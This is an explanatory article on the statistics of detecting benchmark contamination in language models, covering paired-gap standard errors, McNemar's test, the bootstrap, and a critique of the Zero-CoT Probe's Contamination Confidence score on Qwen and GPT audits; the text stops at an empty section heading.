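# Sample Size and the Stability of Contamination Statistics in Black-Box Benchmark Audits

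## Why a contamination measure moves when fewer questions are tested

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Developers and buyers use the share that a language model answers correctly as a measure of its ability, but that measure is not valid if the model was trained on the questions. Contamination is the presence of benchmark items (each a question with its answer), verbatim or reworded, in a model's training data. It can be deliberate, but it can also happen without bad intent. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) mentions scraped web discussions in which people rephrase test questions, and training on text from other models that closely mirrors a benchmark. Many leaderboards still use public questions. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an evaluation program on datasets that developers cannot see,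 partly to avoid contamination, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Opoku and Banahene (2026) point out in *CleanScore* that nobody outside the lab can inspect the training data of most closed models. An outside auditor therefore has to put benchmark questions to the model and compute a contamination statistic from its responses, a number that should be higher if the model has already seen the questions. Queries cost money and good comparison questions take work to write, so the auditor often tests only a sample of the benchmark. If the sample is small, the random variation from which questions were chosen can easily be larger than the effect the auditor is looking for.

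### What the auditor can see

An auditor with text-only access sees only the text the model generates, while an auditor with log-probability access also sees the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word), usually as a logarithm.

Researchers use "black-box" both for methods that need only a model's text output and for methods that need its token probabilities, which causes confusion. Lan and colleagues describe their setting as strictly black-box, meaning that the auditor has no training data and no model parameters, yet two of their four metrics are token probabilities. Opoku and Banahene put "Black-Box" in their subtitle but concede that half of their audit, which scores multiple-choice options by log-probability, is "gray-box in practice". They also describe another group's test as black-box, although it needs the model's likelihoods. Anyone who wants to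 know whether a method will work on a particular commercial model has to check what the method takes as input.

### One item or a whole benchmark

Did the model see this question? Did it see this benchmark? The second is much easier to answer.

If an auditor rewrites one item with different wording or numbers but equal difficulty, a model may get the original right and the new version wrong. Memorization would produce that pattern, but an uncontaminated model often produces it too, because small changes in wording can change whether it answers correctly. Opoku and Banahene cite a survey by Fu and colleagues (2025), who found that detectors aimed at single texts can do no better than guessing on data used in pretraining. Averaging over a benchmark helps because it preserves a small effect that runs in the same direction on every item, while random variation partly cancels, to a degree that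 depends on the number of items.

### Error rates and the standard error

The auditor compares the model's average result on benchmark items with its average on a reference set of matched items that the model cannot have seen. The difference is the gap. A clean model will rarely show a gap of exactly zero, so the auditor needs a rule for how large a gap must be to indicate contamination.

Auditors usually decide whether to flag a model using the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the model were clean and every other assumption of the test held. An auditor who flags a model whenever p is below 0.05 will flag 5% of clean models over many audits, and this percentage is called the false-positive rate. Power is the probability that the audit detects contamination of a stated size when it is present.

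*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 misreadings of these quantities, two of which matter a lot here. One is to read a p-value of 0.01 as a 1% chance that the model is clean. The other is to overlook that a small p-value can come from the failure of any assumption, including ones the auditor did not consider. In a contamination audit, the first assumption to doubt is that the reference items are exactly as hard as the originals. If the rewrites are slightly clumsy, a clean model will show a gap, and a bigger sample will only make the p-value smaller.

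The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies depending on which items are sampled. For a plain accuracy score near 50%, it is √(0.25/n), where n is the number of items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates it as 4 percentage points for 164 items. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

"Stability" can describe either an estimate or a verdict. An estimate is stable if another sample of the same size would give nearly the same gap, which the standard error measures directly, while a verdict is stable if another sample would lead to the same decision, flagged or not flagged. Greenland and colleagues show how the same estimate can lead to different verdicts. In their example, two trials both find a difference of exactly 3, but their standard errors are 2 and 1, which give p-values of 0.13 and 0.003.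 Similarly, when Lan and colleagues cut their test set from 1,000 items to 50, the accuracy gap stays between 7.5 and about 10 points, but their confidence score falls from 1.000 to 0.578, close to its no-evidence value of 0.5.

### The standard error of a paired gap

Say the auditor tests n items, each in its original form and in one matched version, and marks every answer right or wrong. Each pair then gets a difference score D:

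- D = +1 if the model gets only the original right
- D = −1 if it gets only the matched version right
- D = 0 if it gets both right or both wrong

The gap, g, is the average of D. Pairs with D = +1 or −1 are discordant pairs; write d for their share. The variance of D is the average of D² minus the square of the average of D. Since D² equals 1 for a discordant pair and 0 otherwise, its average is just d. So the variance per item is d − g², and

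standard error of the gap = √((d − g²) / n).

If the gap is 8 points and 30% of pairs are discordant, 19% of items favor the original and 11% favor the matched version. The variance per item is 0.30 − 0.0064 = 0.2936, so the standard deviation is about 0.54, nearly seven times the gap. At 50 items the standard error is about 0.077, which puts the gap about one standard error from zero, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap is 2.1 standard errors from zero at 200 items and 4.7 at 1,000.

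Pairing the questions reduces the variance in this calculation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that comparing two models on the same questions removes the part of the variance that comes from some questions being easy for both. The same algebra holds for one model on two versions of a question. If the auditor had used unrelated questions for the reference set, with accuracies of 50% and 42%, the variance would have been 0.25 + 0.2436 = 0.4936, about two thirds larger than with pairing for the same 8-point gap.

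### How many items for 80% power

Contamination predicts a direction (better on the originals), so a one-sided test is reasonable. At the 5% level the sample gap has to exceed 1.645 standard errors. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true gap has to sit a further 0.842 standard errors above it, because a normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.842 standard errors below its true value only 20% of the time. Setting g equal to (1.645 + 0.842) standard errors and solving for n gives

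n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (d − g²) / g².

In the example, this is 6.18 × 0.2936 / 0.0064, or about 280 items. A two-sided test at the same level would need about 360. Miller gives the general formula and calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions, under assumptions he considers reasonable.

If the share of discordant pairs stays the same, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of items needed, and a 4-point gap needs about 1,150. A leak that covered only some of the items also raises this number, because it reduces the average gap.

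The same normal approximation gives the chance that two auditors with separate random samples reach opposite verdicts. If the power is P, that chance is 2P(1 − P).

| Items | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | One-sided p for a sample gap of exactly 8 points | Power | Chance that two samples disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.077 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 27% | 40% |
| 200 | 0.038 | 2.1 | 0.018 | 67% | 44% |
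| 284 | 0.032 | 2.5 | 0.006 | 80% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.017 | 4.7 | below 0.00001 | over 99% | under 1% |

Going from 50 items to 200 halves the standard error but makes the two auditors slightly more likely to disagree. Disagreement peaks where power is 50%, which here is at about 124 items. With fewer items, the auditors agree more often because both usually miss the contamination. Repeatable verdicts are therefore reassuring only when power is also adequate. Even with the conventional 80% power, disagreement is common. Greenland and colleagues make the same calculation for medical studies and find that two studies, each with 80% power, will fall on opposite sides of the cut-off 32% of the time.

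### McNemar's test and the five-pair minimum

These figures rely on the normal approximation, which becomes unreliable in small audits with few discordant pairs (items the model gets right in one form and wrong in the other). McNemar's test, a standard alternative for right-or-wrong marks, uses only the discordant pairs, because items the model gets right in both forms or wrong in both contain no information about which form it does better on.

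If the model has no advantage on the originals, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin toss. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) give the exact form of the test in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. With k discordant pairs, the one-sided p-value is the probability that k fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly, in the stated direction, as the observed pairs.

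The exact one-sided test cannot give a p-value below 0.05 with fewer than five discordant pairs. Four pairs that all favor the original give p = (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or 0.0625, and five give 1/32, about 0.031. If one pair goes the other way, the test needs at least eight pairs, split seven to one.

Whether an audit reaches the floor depends on the share of discordant pairs as well as the number of items. If 30% of pairs are discordant, a sample of 50 items yields about 15. If the model gets nearly every item right or nearly every item wrong, the share might be 5%, which yields only two or three. An audit with so few discordant pairs will probably report "no evidence of contamination" whether or not the model was trained on the benchmark.

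In the running example, 200 items give 60 discordant pairs, split 38 to 22, and the exact one-sided p-value is 0.026. The closest whole-number equivalent at 50 items is a split of 10 to 6, with a p-value of 0.23. Both p-values are higher than the normal approximation suggests, as is generally true of the exact test. Fagerland and colleagues calculated the false-positive rate of the two-sided version over 9,595 scenarios and found it barely above 3% even with 100 pairs, against a nominal 5%. This conservatism reduces the test's power. They recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and so gives 0.020 for the 200-item example. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. To detect a 25-point difference with 80% power, it needed 43 pairs on average, compared with 49 for the exact test.

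### Scores finer than right or wrong

Marking answers right or wrong discards most of the information in the model's probabilities. Suppose training on an item raises the probability of the correct answer from 5% to 25%, but a wrong answer is still more likely. An auditor who marks only the model's top answer records "wrong" before and after training, so the item adds nothing to the contamination measure. It would add 0.20 if the auditor scored the probability of the correct answer instead.

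Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts, the variation between questions and the randomness of the model's answer to a given question. Scoring the probability of the correct answer removes the second part. In his worked example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the first part is 1/12 and the second is 1/6, so using probabilities cuts the variance by two thirds. An auditor could then get the same precision from a third of the questions. The exact fraction is specific to that example, but Wang measured both parts across many pairs of models and found that randomness in the answers is typically the larger one, so there is usually a lot of variance to remove.

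An auditor can remove the variance from sampling answers only with log-probability access, and only if the model answers straight away, without writing out its reasoning first. With text-only access, the auditor can reduce this variance by asking each question several times and averaging the results. In Miller's example, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. In his paired comparison on 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5.

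Miller advises against trying to remove the randomness by setting the model to always give its most likely answer. This setting rounds each answer's probability to 0 or 1, which moves the variation into the differences between questions, where asking the same questions again cannot reduce it. In one of his examples, this triples the minimum variance, from 1/12 to 1/4.

### The bootstrap

McNemar's test requires binary outcomes, so it can't handle a continuous score such as a probability of 0.37. For continuous scores, Lan and colleagues use the bootstrap, which estimates the sampling variation from the sample itself. The auditor draws n items with replacement from the n tested items, so some repeat and others drop out, and recomputes the gap. Repeating this thousands of times gives a spread of gaps that approximates the spread across fresh samples. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary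 for a simple average over many questions, where the formula gives the same answer, and reserves it for complicated sampling schemes or statistics with no convenient formula.

The bootstrap is easy to misuse when items come in groups. If an auditor writes five rewordings of each of 200 questions, the 1,000 results are not independent, because rewordings of one question tend to succeed or fail together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. Ignoring the grouping can make the standard error much too small. On DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points without allowing for the grouping and 1.34 after allowing for it.

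Resampling does not add information. If a 50-item sample happens to contain three discordant pairs, every bootstrap resample draws its discordant pairs from those same three.

### Drawing from a benchmark that runs out

All the standard errors so far treat the supply of items as endless. A real benchmark has N items, and an auditor who draws n of them without replacement gradually uses it up. Crowhurst and Zhang (2026), in *Finite Population Sampling as n to N*, give the standard correction: with s² for the variance per item,

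variance of the average = (1 − n/N) × s²/n.

The factor 1 − n/N is the finite-population correction, which hardly matters when the sample is a small fraction of the benchmark. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) uses a nearly identical factor to correct a bootstrap on paired differences, and reports that it reduces the standard error by 5% when the sample is a tenth of the benchmark and by 29% when it is half. At n = N the variance is zero, because the only possible sample is the whole benchmark.

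Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, scored models on random subsets of 44 text benchmarks and compared the results with the full scores. The average error was 7.4 points with 2% of the items, 3.2 with 10%, 2.1 with 20% and 1.05 with 50%. The error halves between 20% and 50%, although the square-root rule alone predicts a fall of only 37%; the finite-population correction accounts for the rest. In Opoku and Banahene's simulated benchmarks of 2,400 items, going from 120 sampled items to 1,200 narrows the normal-approximation interval by a factor of 4.3, compared with the 3.2 that the square-root rule alone predicts.

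Ling and colleagues also found that most random subsets give scores close to the full score, while a few give scores far from it. A subset that misrepresents one model's score tends to misrepresent many others, because the same questions are hard for different models. An auditor who tests ten models on one sample should therefore not treat ten similar unexpected results as ten independent pieces of evidence. The gap between a model's scores on two versions of the same questions is partly protected from this problem, because an unusually easy sample raises both scores.

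A natural way to check stability is to draw repeated subsamples from a benchmark of 1,000 items and measure how much the gap varies. In the running example, the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points across subsamples of 900 items. That spread is small because any two of these subsamples share at least 800 items. Crowhurst and Zhang explain that the spread narrows near full size because less of the population is left to randomize, not because the subsamples give new information about an unknown quantity. If the 1,000 items are themselves treated as a sample from a larger supply of similar questions, the standard error at 900 items is 1.8 points, three times as large.

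The arithmetic behind the difference is short:

s²/n = (1 − n/N) × s²/n + s²/N.

The first term on the right arises because the auditor tested only part of the benchmark, and the second because the benchmark is one of many that someone might have written. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) makes this split for finite-population sampling in general. Repeated subsampling reveals only the first term, and the second stays the same size no matter how many of the N items the auditor tests.

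The right standard error depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the choice of items. Miller works with the wider universe throughout. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) likewise keeps the ordinary interval for claims about the larger population, and uses the corrected one only to check results against a fixed set of items. Opoku and Banahene take the benchmark itself as their target, so an auditor who tests every item has no item-sampling error.

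That last choice makes sense for measuring how large the gap is on this benchmark. To judge whether the gap is evidence of contamination, Opoku and Banahene separate the part due to exposure from the part that rewriting alone would cause. A clean model also has a gap on the full benchmark, because some questions happen to suit it better in one wording than in another. With 1,000 items and 30% discordant pairs, each equally likely to favor either wording, the gap would have a standard deviation of √(0.30/1,000), or about 1.7 points. An auditor who tested all 1,000 items and applied the correction would get a standard error of zero and might take a one-point gap as proof of contamination, when it is very weak evidence even though it describes the benchmark exactly. To test for contamination, the auditor should use the uncorrected standard error or run McNemar's test on all the pairs.

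## The Zero-CoT Probe on 50 to 1,000 competition problems

Lan and colleagues used a method they call the Zero-CoT Probe, whose confidence score fell from 1.000 to 0.578 when they cut their test set from 1,000 items to 50. The probe makes a model answer without chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out before its final answer. The model answers benchmark questions first, then matched questions with different numbers, and the probe compares the results. It is mainly meant to detect contamination with reworded questions, which tests for verbatim recall tend to miss.

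### Why the model has to answer without reasoning

A capable model that can reason in writing solves most problems whether or not it has seen them, so contamination barely changes its score. Lan and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model's technical report lists GSM8K as training data. With reasoning allowed, the model got 95.8% of the originals and 96.2% of the matched questions right. Without reasoning, it got 45.8% of the originals and 33.4% of the matched questions right.

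Their proposed explanation is that training on a question, even a reworded one, teaches the model a direct link from the question's meaning to its answer, which it can use without working anything out. The model has no such link for a new question of the same difficulty, and it usually fails to answer that question without written steps.

An audit has four steps:

1. Build the reference set. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrites each question with new wording and new numbers of similar size, keeps the solution method, and works out the new answer. Two other models check the result, and a question enters the set only if both accept it.
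2. Suppress the reasoning. With an open-weight model, the auditor starts the model's reply with a phrase that announces the final answer, so that the next tokens have to be the answer itself. Closed models rarely allow this, so there the auditor adds an instruction to return only the answer.
3. Score the model on both sets.
4. Test whether the average is higher on the originals, and convert the p-value into a score called Contamination Confidence.

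In one of the paper's examples, a 12-inch stack of 6 books has 80 pages to the inch, so the books average 160 pages each. The reference version has a 15-inch stack of 5 notebooks with 90 pages to the inch, which changes the answer to 270. The numbers have to change because a memorized answer would still be correct if the problem were only reworded.

The probe works only if the reference questions are as hard as the originals. Five students checked 100 reference questions for GSM8K and 100 for MATH, a set of competition problems. They found 99 correct in each set and judged 93 of the GSM8K questions and 94 of the MATH questions to be as hard as the originals. This suggests that the questions are similarly hard for a person working on paper, but the probe needs them to be equally hard for a model that can't write anything down. A better check is GSM1K, a newer imitation of GSM8K that the tested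 models should not have seen. Without reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math got 23.5% of the original GSM1K questions right and 22.0% of the reference questions. DeepSeek-Math did worse on the originals, with 16.0% against 21.5%. These results give no sign that the originals are consistently easier.

The instruction to skip reasoning also works fairly well on closed models. GPT-4o gave a bare answer to 94.2% of the originals in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and to 92.8% of the reference questions. GPT-5.1 did so at least 98.6% of the time, and both models always did so on GSM8K. GPT-4o failed to follow the instruction slightly more often on the reference questions, which should shrink the gap if it has any effect.

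### Four metrics and the access each needs

- **Accuracy** is 1 if the answer given without reasoning is correct and 0 otherwise. It needs text-only access and an answer key.
- **Consistency** is 1 if that answer matches the one the model gives when it is free to reason, and 0 otherwise. It needs text-only access but no answer key.
- **First-token probability** is the probability the model gives to the first token of the correct answer. It needs log-probability access and an answer key.
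- **All-token probability** is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in the correct answer. It also needs log-probability access and an answer key.

To get the all-token probability, the auditor feeds in the correct answer one token at a time and records the probability of each next correct token, even if the model would have written something else. The metric is the geometric mean of these probabilities. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.08 and the geometric mean is its cube root, about 0.43. Taking the root keeps long answers from scoring lower just for being long. An interface that returns probabilities only for the tokens a model generates, plus a few alternatives, is not enough for this metric when the model prefers a wrong answer.

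### From a p-value to Contamination Confidence

Lan and colleagues compute a one-sided p-value for each metric, using McNemar's test for accuracy and consistency and a bootstrap of 10,000 resamples for the two probabilities. They then want a number closer to the probability that the model is contaminated, which is what an auditor would like to know.

The conversion uses a Bayes factor, which measures how many times more probable the data are if the model is contaminated than if it is clean. Calculating it exactly requires assuming how large a gap contamination would cause. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015) recommends an upper bound on the Bayes factor that needs only the p-value.

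A simple case shows where the bound comes from. If the model is clean, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its probability density is 1 everywhere. If the model is contaminated, small p-values are more common. Suppose their density is a·p^(a−1), where a lies between 0 and 1 and a smaller a means a stronger concentration near zero. The Bayes factor is this density divided by 1. To find the value of a most favorable to contamination, take the logarithm, ln a + (a − 1) ln p, and set its derivative to zero:

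1/a + ln p = 0, so a = −1/ln p.

With this value p^a equals 1/e, and the density becomes

largest Bayes factor = 1/(−e p ln p).

When p is above 1/e (about 0.37), the best value of a would exceed 1, so the bound stays at 1. Bayarri and colleagues report that the bound holds under much more general conditions than this family of densities.

Contamination Confidence assumes even odds before the audit, so that the Bayes factor gives the odds afterwards. Converting odds B into a probability gives B/(B + 1), and therefore

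Contamination Confidence = 1/(1 − e p ln p).

For p = 0.05, the Bayes factor is at most 2.46 and the confidence is 0.71. For p = 0.01, the Bayes factor is at most 7.99 and the confidence is 0.89. These confidence values are well below the 95% and 99% that people usually infer when they misread the p-values.

These probabilities can still be far too high because they represent the best case for contamination. The revised version of the probe paper accordingly describes the score as an upper bound on the probability of contamination. Bayarri and colleagues give an example of a test with very low power in which a p-value of 0.01 corresponds to an actual Bayes factor of 1.29. With even prior odds, that Bayes factor gives a probability of 0.56, whereas the bound gives 0.89. Small audits tend to have low power, so the overstatement is likely to be worst for them. *A universal robust bound for the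 intrinsic Bayes factor* (2024) also notes that the bound for a given p-value is the same at any sample size, whereas a real Bayes factor changes. In one-sided tests like the probe's, the actual Bayes factor can even exceed the bound, although Bayarri and colleagues say that such violations tend to be minor.

The score also depends on the assumption of even prior odds. If an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is contaminated, a p-value of 0.01 raises this to at most 47%. The score cannot go below 0.5, so it cannot reflect evidence that a model is clean. A gap of zero gives 0.5 whether the test uses ten items or ten thousand.

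### The downsampling experiment

Lan and colleagues contaminated a model to find out how many items the probe needs. They split Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad-level problems, in half. They wrote six rewordings of every problem in one half and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math on these rewordings, first on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning. Then they ran the probe on the original wording of these problems, using samples of five sizes.

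Each cell below gives the Contamination Confidence, followed by the score on the originals and the score on the reference questions.

| Items | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | First-token probability | All-token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.578 (28.0 v 18.0) | 0.500 (30.0 v 28.0) | 0.951 (0.395 v 0.225) | 0.867 (0.614 v 0.504) |
| 100 | 0.794 (28.0 v 18.0) | 0.500 (28.0 v 26.0) | 0.946 (0.384 v 0.255) | 0.997 (0.599 v 0.475) |
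| 200 | 0.888 (24.5 v 17.0) | 0.632 (29.5 v 24.0) | 0.973 (0.348 v 0.255) | above 0.998 (0.584 v 0.485) |
| 500 | 0.999 (26.0 v 17.8) | 0.590 (30.8 v 28.0) | above 0.998 (0.323 v 0.207) | above 0.998 (0.584 v 0.495) |
| 1,000 | 1.000 (26.7 v 16.7) | 0.986 (28.7 v 23.8) | above 0.998 (0.342 v 0.211) | above 0.998 (0.587 v 0.491) |

"Above 0.998" means that none of the 10,000 bootstrap resamples went against contamination. One contrary resample would give p = 0.0001, which converts to 0.998.

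Lan and colleagues sort the metrics into three tiers. They rate the two probabilities as highly stable, with confidence above 0.94 from as few as 50 to 100 items, and recommend them whenever an auditor can get them. Accuracy is in the middle tier and needs about 200 to 500 items. Consistency needs about 1,000, and they recommend it only when the benchmark's answers are secret.

### The same scores at 50 and at 100 items

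Accuracy is 28% against 18% in the two smallest samples, yet the confidence rises from 0.578 to 0.794. The exact one-sided McNemar test reproduces both confidence values, so the results on individual questions can be worked out.

With 50 items, the model got 14 originals and 9 reference questions right. A confidence of 0.578 corresponds to 13 discordant pairs, 9 in favor of the original and 4 in favor of the reference version. The probability that 13 fair coin tosses give at least 9 heads is 1,093/8,192, or 0.133, so

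−e × 0.133 × ln 0.133 = 0.73, and 1/(1 + 0.73) = 0.578.

With 100 items, the model got 28 and 18 right. The 22 discordant pairs split 16 to 6, with a p-value of 0.026. The same formula gives 0.794. The estimated gap is 10 points in both samples, but its standard error, by the formula for a paired gap, falls from 7.1 points to 4.6. The 95% interval therefore narrows from about (−4, 24) points to about (1, 19).

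At 200 items the gap happens to be smaller, at 7.5 points, but the confidence still rises to 0.888. If the model had stayed at 28% and 18%, with 22% of pairs discordant, the confidence would have been 0.970.

### How well the three tiers hold up

The text overstates the result for 50 items. All-token probability has a confidence of only 0.867 at that size, so "above 0.94" holds for both probability metrics only at 100 items or more. First-token probability has the higher confidence at 50 items, but all-token probability has the higher confidence at 100.

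The confidence for consistency falls from 0.632 at 200 problems to 0.590 at 500, because the gap is only 2.8 points at 500, compared with 5.5 at 200 and 4.9 at 1,000. Swings of this size are ordinary sampling variation. On the half of Omni-MATH kept out of training, consistency had a confidence of 0.636, higher than the 0.590 on 500 contaminated problems.

Consistency is weak, probably because it uses the model's own reasoned answer in place of the answer key. Even with reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math solved only about 24% of the held-out half before fine-tuning. On problems this hard, the metric often compares two wrong answers, and their agreement is little evidence that the model remembers the right one.

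The bigger problem is that the table gives one result per sample size, with no spread over repeated samples, so it is weak evidence about stability. The spread can be estimated roughly for accuracy. If the true gap is 10 points and 22% of pairs are discordant, the normal approximation implies that about two thirds of 50-item samples would give a confidence between roughly 0.5 and 0.93. A second auditor with another 50 problems could therefore easily have found no sign of contamination, or apparently strong evidence of it. With 200 items, the corresponding range is about 0.83 to above 0.999.

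It is also unclear how far the ranking extends beyond one model and one benchmark. The probability metrics beat accuracy at 50, 100 and 200 items, as expected of scores that keep more information. But first-token probability did worse than accuracy in two of the paper's other experiments. On 500 GSM8K training questions with aggressive rewording, the confidence for Qwen2.5-Math was 0.996 with accuracy and 0.940 with first-token probability. For Qwen3-8B, which Lan and colleagues trained on a mixture of reworded and renumbered questions, it was 0.987 with accuracy and 0.954 with first-token probability. (The percentages in that test fit a sample of 245 items.) This may be partly because many answers are numbers. The first token of a number can be a single digit, which a model may guess quite well without having seen the question.

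All-token probability did best in both of those tests, with a confidence above 0.998, but its values in the downsampling table don't match the paper's main results. For the same fine-tuned model on the contaminated half of Omni-MATH, the all-token averages are 0.305 and 0.180 in the main results but 0.587 and 0.491 in the table's 1,000-item row. The other three metrics in that row are close to their values in the main results. The two sets of all-token figures are very unlikely to come from the same calculation, so the table is not a reliable guide to the exact number of items this metric needs.

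The contamination was also heavy. The model saw every tested problem, in six rewordings, late in its training. A model that saw only some of the problems, once and early in pretraining, would probably show a much smaller gap, and every metric would then need more items. The 50 to 100 items are best read as the number the probability metrics need in favorable conditions.

### Confidence does not measure severity

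Lan and colleagues present Contamination Confidence as a measure of "both the likelihood and severity of contamination". They argue that a simple yes or no hides differences in how often models saw a benchmark and how much of it they saw. That is a good reason to want a continuous measure, but a score derived only from a p-value can't measure severity. The accuracy rows at 50 and 100 items come from the same model with the same training and the same measured gap, so any difference between their scores reflects the number of problems tested rather than the severity of contamination.

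The score can also put models in the wrong order. If 22% of pairs are discordant, a 2-point gap measured on 5,000 items would get a confidence of about 0.98, whereas the 10-point gap on 50 items got 0.578.

In the paper's own data, the smaller of two differences also has the higher confidence. On GSM1K, which Lan and colleagues treat as clean, Qwen2.5-Math's first-token probability is 0.023 higher on the originals than on the reference questions, with a confidence of 0.559. On the GSM8K test set, the difference is 0.019 and the confidence is 0.819. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 questions, and the GSM1K sample had no more than 500.

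If two models take the same items and have similar shares of discordant pairs, the one with the larger gap will get the higher confidence, so the score can rank them. But it is a poor scale because it stays at 0.5 for small gaps and close to 1 for large ones. Four of the five all-token results in the downsampling table are 0.997 or higher. The gap itself, with an interval around it, is a better guide to severity. For the test on the mixture of reworded and renumbered questions, Lan and colleagues also report an effect size. For accuracy it is 0.42, which matches the surplus of pairs favoring the original as a share of all discordant pairs (26 of 62). Unlike the confidence, the effect size does not grow just because the sample does.

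### The audits of Qwen and GPT models

Lan and colleagues applied the probe to two open-weight Qwen models and two closed GPT models, using the GSM8K test set and MATH-500. They had only the two text-based metrics for the GPT models.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, originals v reference (%) | Confidence: accuracy | Confidence: consistency | Confidence: first-token | Confidence: all-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
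| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM8K | 29.7 v 28.1 | 0.617 | 0.816 | 0.819 | 0.998 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH-500 | 34.0 v 32.4 | 0.520 | 0.501 | above 0.998 | above 0.998 |
| Qwen3 | GSM8K | 27.8 v 27.1 | 0.501 | 0.590 | 0.543 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3 | MATH-500 | 29.4 v 26.0 | 0.715 | 0.514 | above 0.998 | above 0.998 |
| GPT-4o | GSM8K | 55.7 v 53.0 | 0.855 | 0.790 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | MATH-500 | 38.0 v 32.9 | 0.984 | 0.989 | – | – |
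| GPT-5.1 | GSM8K | 54.9 v 53.7 | 0.550 | 0.509 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | MATH-500 | 39.6 v 37.6 | 0.549 | 0.521 | – | – |

The result for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 depends on the metric. An auditor with text-only access would see confidences of 0.520 and 0.501 and report no evidence of contamination, while one with access to log-probabilities would see two scores above 0.998.

Other evidence supports the probability metrics here. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the base version of Qwen2.5-Math the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let it continue. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1. Qwen2.5-Math also answered 53.6% of these truncated problems correctly. On problems released in May 2025, after the model came out, its exact completion rate fell to zero.

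*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measures how often models can complete a problem because its ending is predictable. On 60 recent competition problems, none of seven models produced an exact completion from the first 40% or 60% of the text. Given the first 80%, they did so in 8.6% of cases, often because only a stock phrase remained, such as a request to find m + n. The figure from Wu and colleagues uses the safer 60% cut. After Anand excluded MATH-500 problems that models from other families could also largely complete, the remaining completions covered 11.4% of the benchmark for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and at most 1.6% for any model outside the Qwen2.5 family.

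Comparing accuracy on 500 items therefore almost certainly failed to detect real contamination. The gap was 1.6 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 5 points. Training seems to have made the right answers more probable without often making them the model's top choice.

The probability metrics may favor the original questions even when a model has never seen them. In all eight comparisons that Lan and colleagues report on questions they consider clean, the originals score higher than the reference questions, by between 0.001 and 0.023. One possible cause is that people who write problems choose numbers that give tidy answers, to which a model may assign higher probability even if the problem is new to it. Like any mismatch in difficulty, this small advantage would give a clean model a high confidence in a large enough audit. It is too small to explain the MATH-500 results for Qwen2.5-Math,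 where the differences are 0.087 and 0.074. It could matter for GSM8K, where the all-token difference behind the score of 0.998 is 0.033, only about twice the 0.017 that the same metric shows on GSM1K.

The audits also lack a fixed threshold. Lan and colleagues count the text-based metrics as flagging Qwen2.5-Math on GSM8K, where accuracy has a confidence of 0.617. They describe Qwen3's results on the same benchmark as baseline, although one of them has a confidence of 0.590. The corresponding p-values are about 0.10 and 0.12.

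For GPT-5.1, all four results are close to 0.5. An earlier version of the paper explained this by saying that OpenAI had probably filtered its training data. The revised version drops that explanation and says the comparison with GPT-4o is not a claim about GPT-5.1's training data.

The revision is right to be cautious. GPT-5.1's accuracy gap on MATH-500 is 2.0 points. Its confidence score implies that about 18% of pairs were discordant, which gives a standard error of about 1.9 points and a 95% interval from roughly −2 to 6. That interval includes GPT-4o's gap of 5.1 points. If treated as independent, the two gaps differ by about 1.3 standard errors, which is weak evidence that the models differ, even though one has a confidence of 0.984 and the other 0.549.

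An audit of this size would detect a true 5-point gap about 84% of the time at the 5% level, but a 2-point gap only about 28% of the time. The baseline result is moderate evidence against a gap of 5 points or more on MATH-500. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions, the limit is about 3 points. Neither result is much evidence for or against contamination that raises the probability of correct answers without changing many of the answers. Qwen2.5-Math's text-based scores on MATH-500 were even closer to 0.5 than GPT-5.1's, even though Qwen2.5-Math could recite more than half of the benchmark.

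## Predicting how many items an audit needs before running it

The audit of GPT-5.1 on MATH-500 could probably have detected a gap of 5 points but not one of 2 points. That estimate came from the audit's own results, but an auditor with a budget needs one before starting. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula that uses a trial on questions of known contamination status to predict how many items an audit needs. In their main test, the formula underestimated the number in all nine usable cases, and they replaced it with a simulation.

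### When the model saw only part of the benchmark

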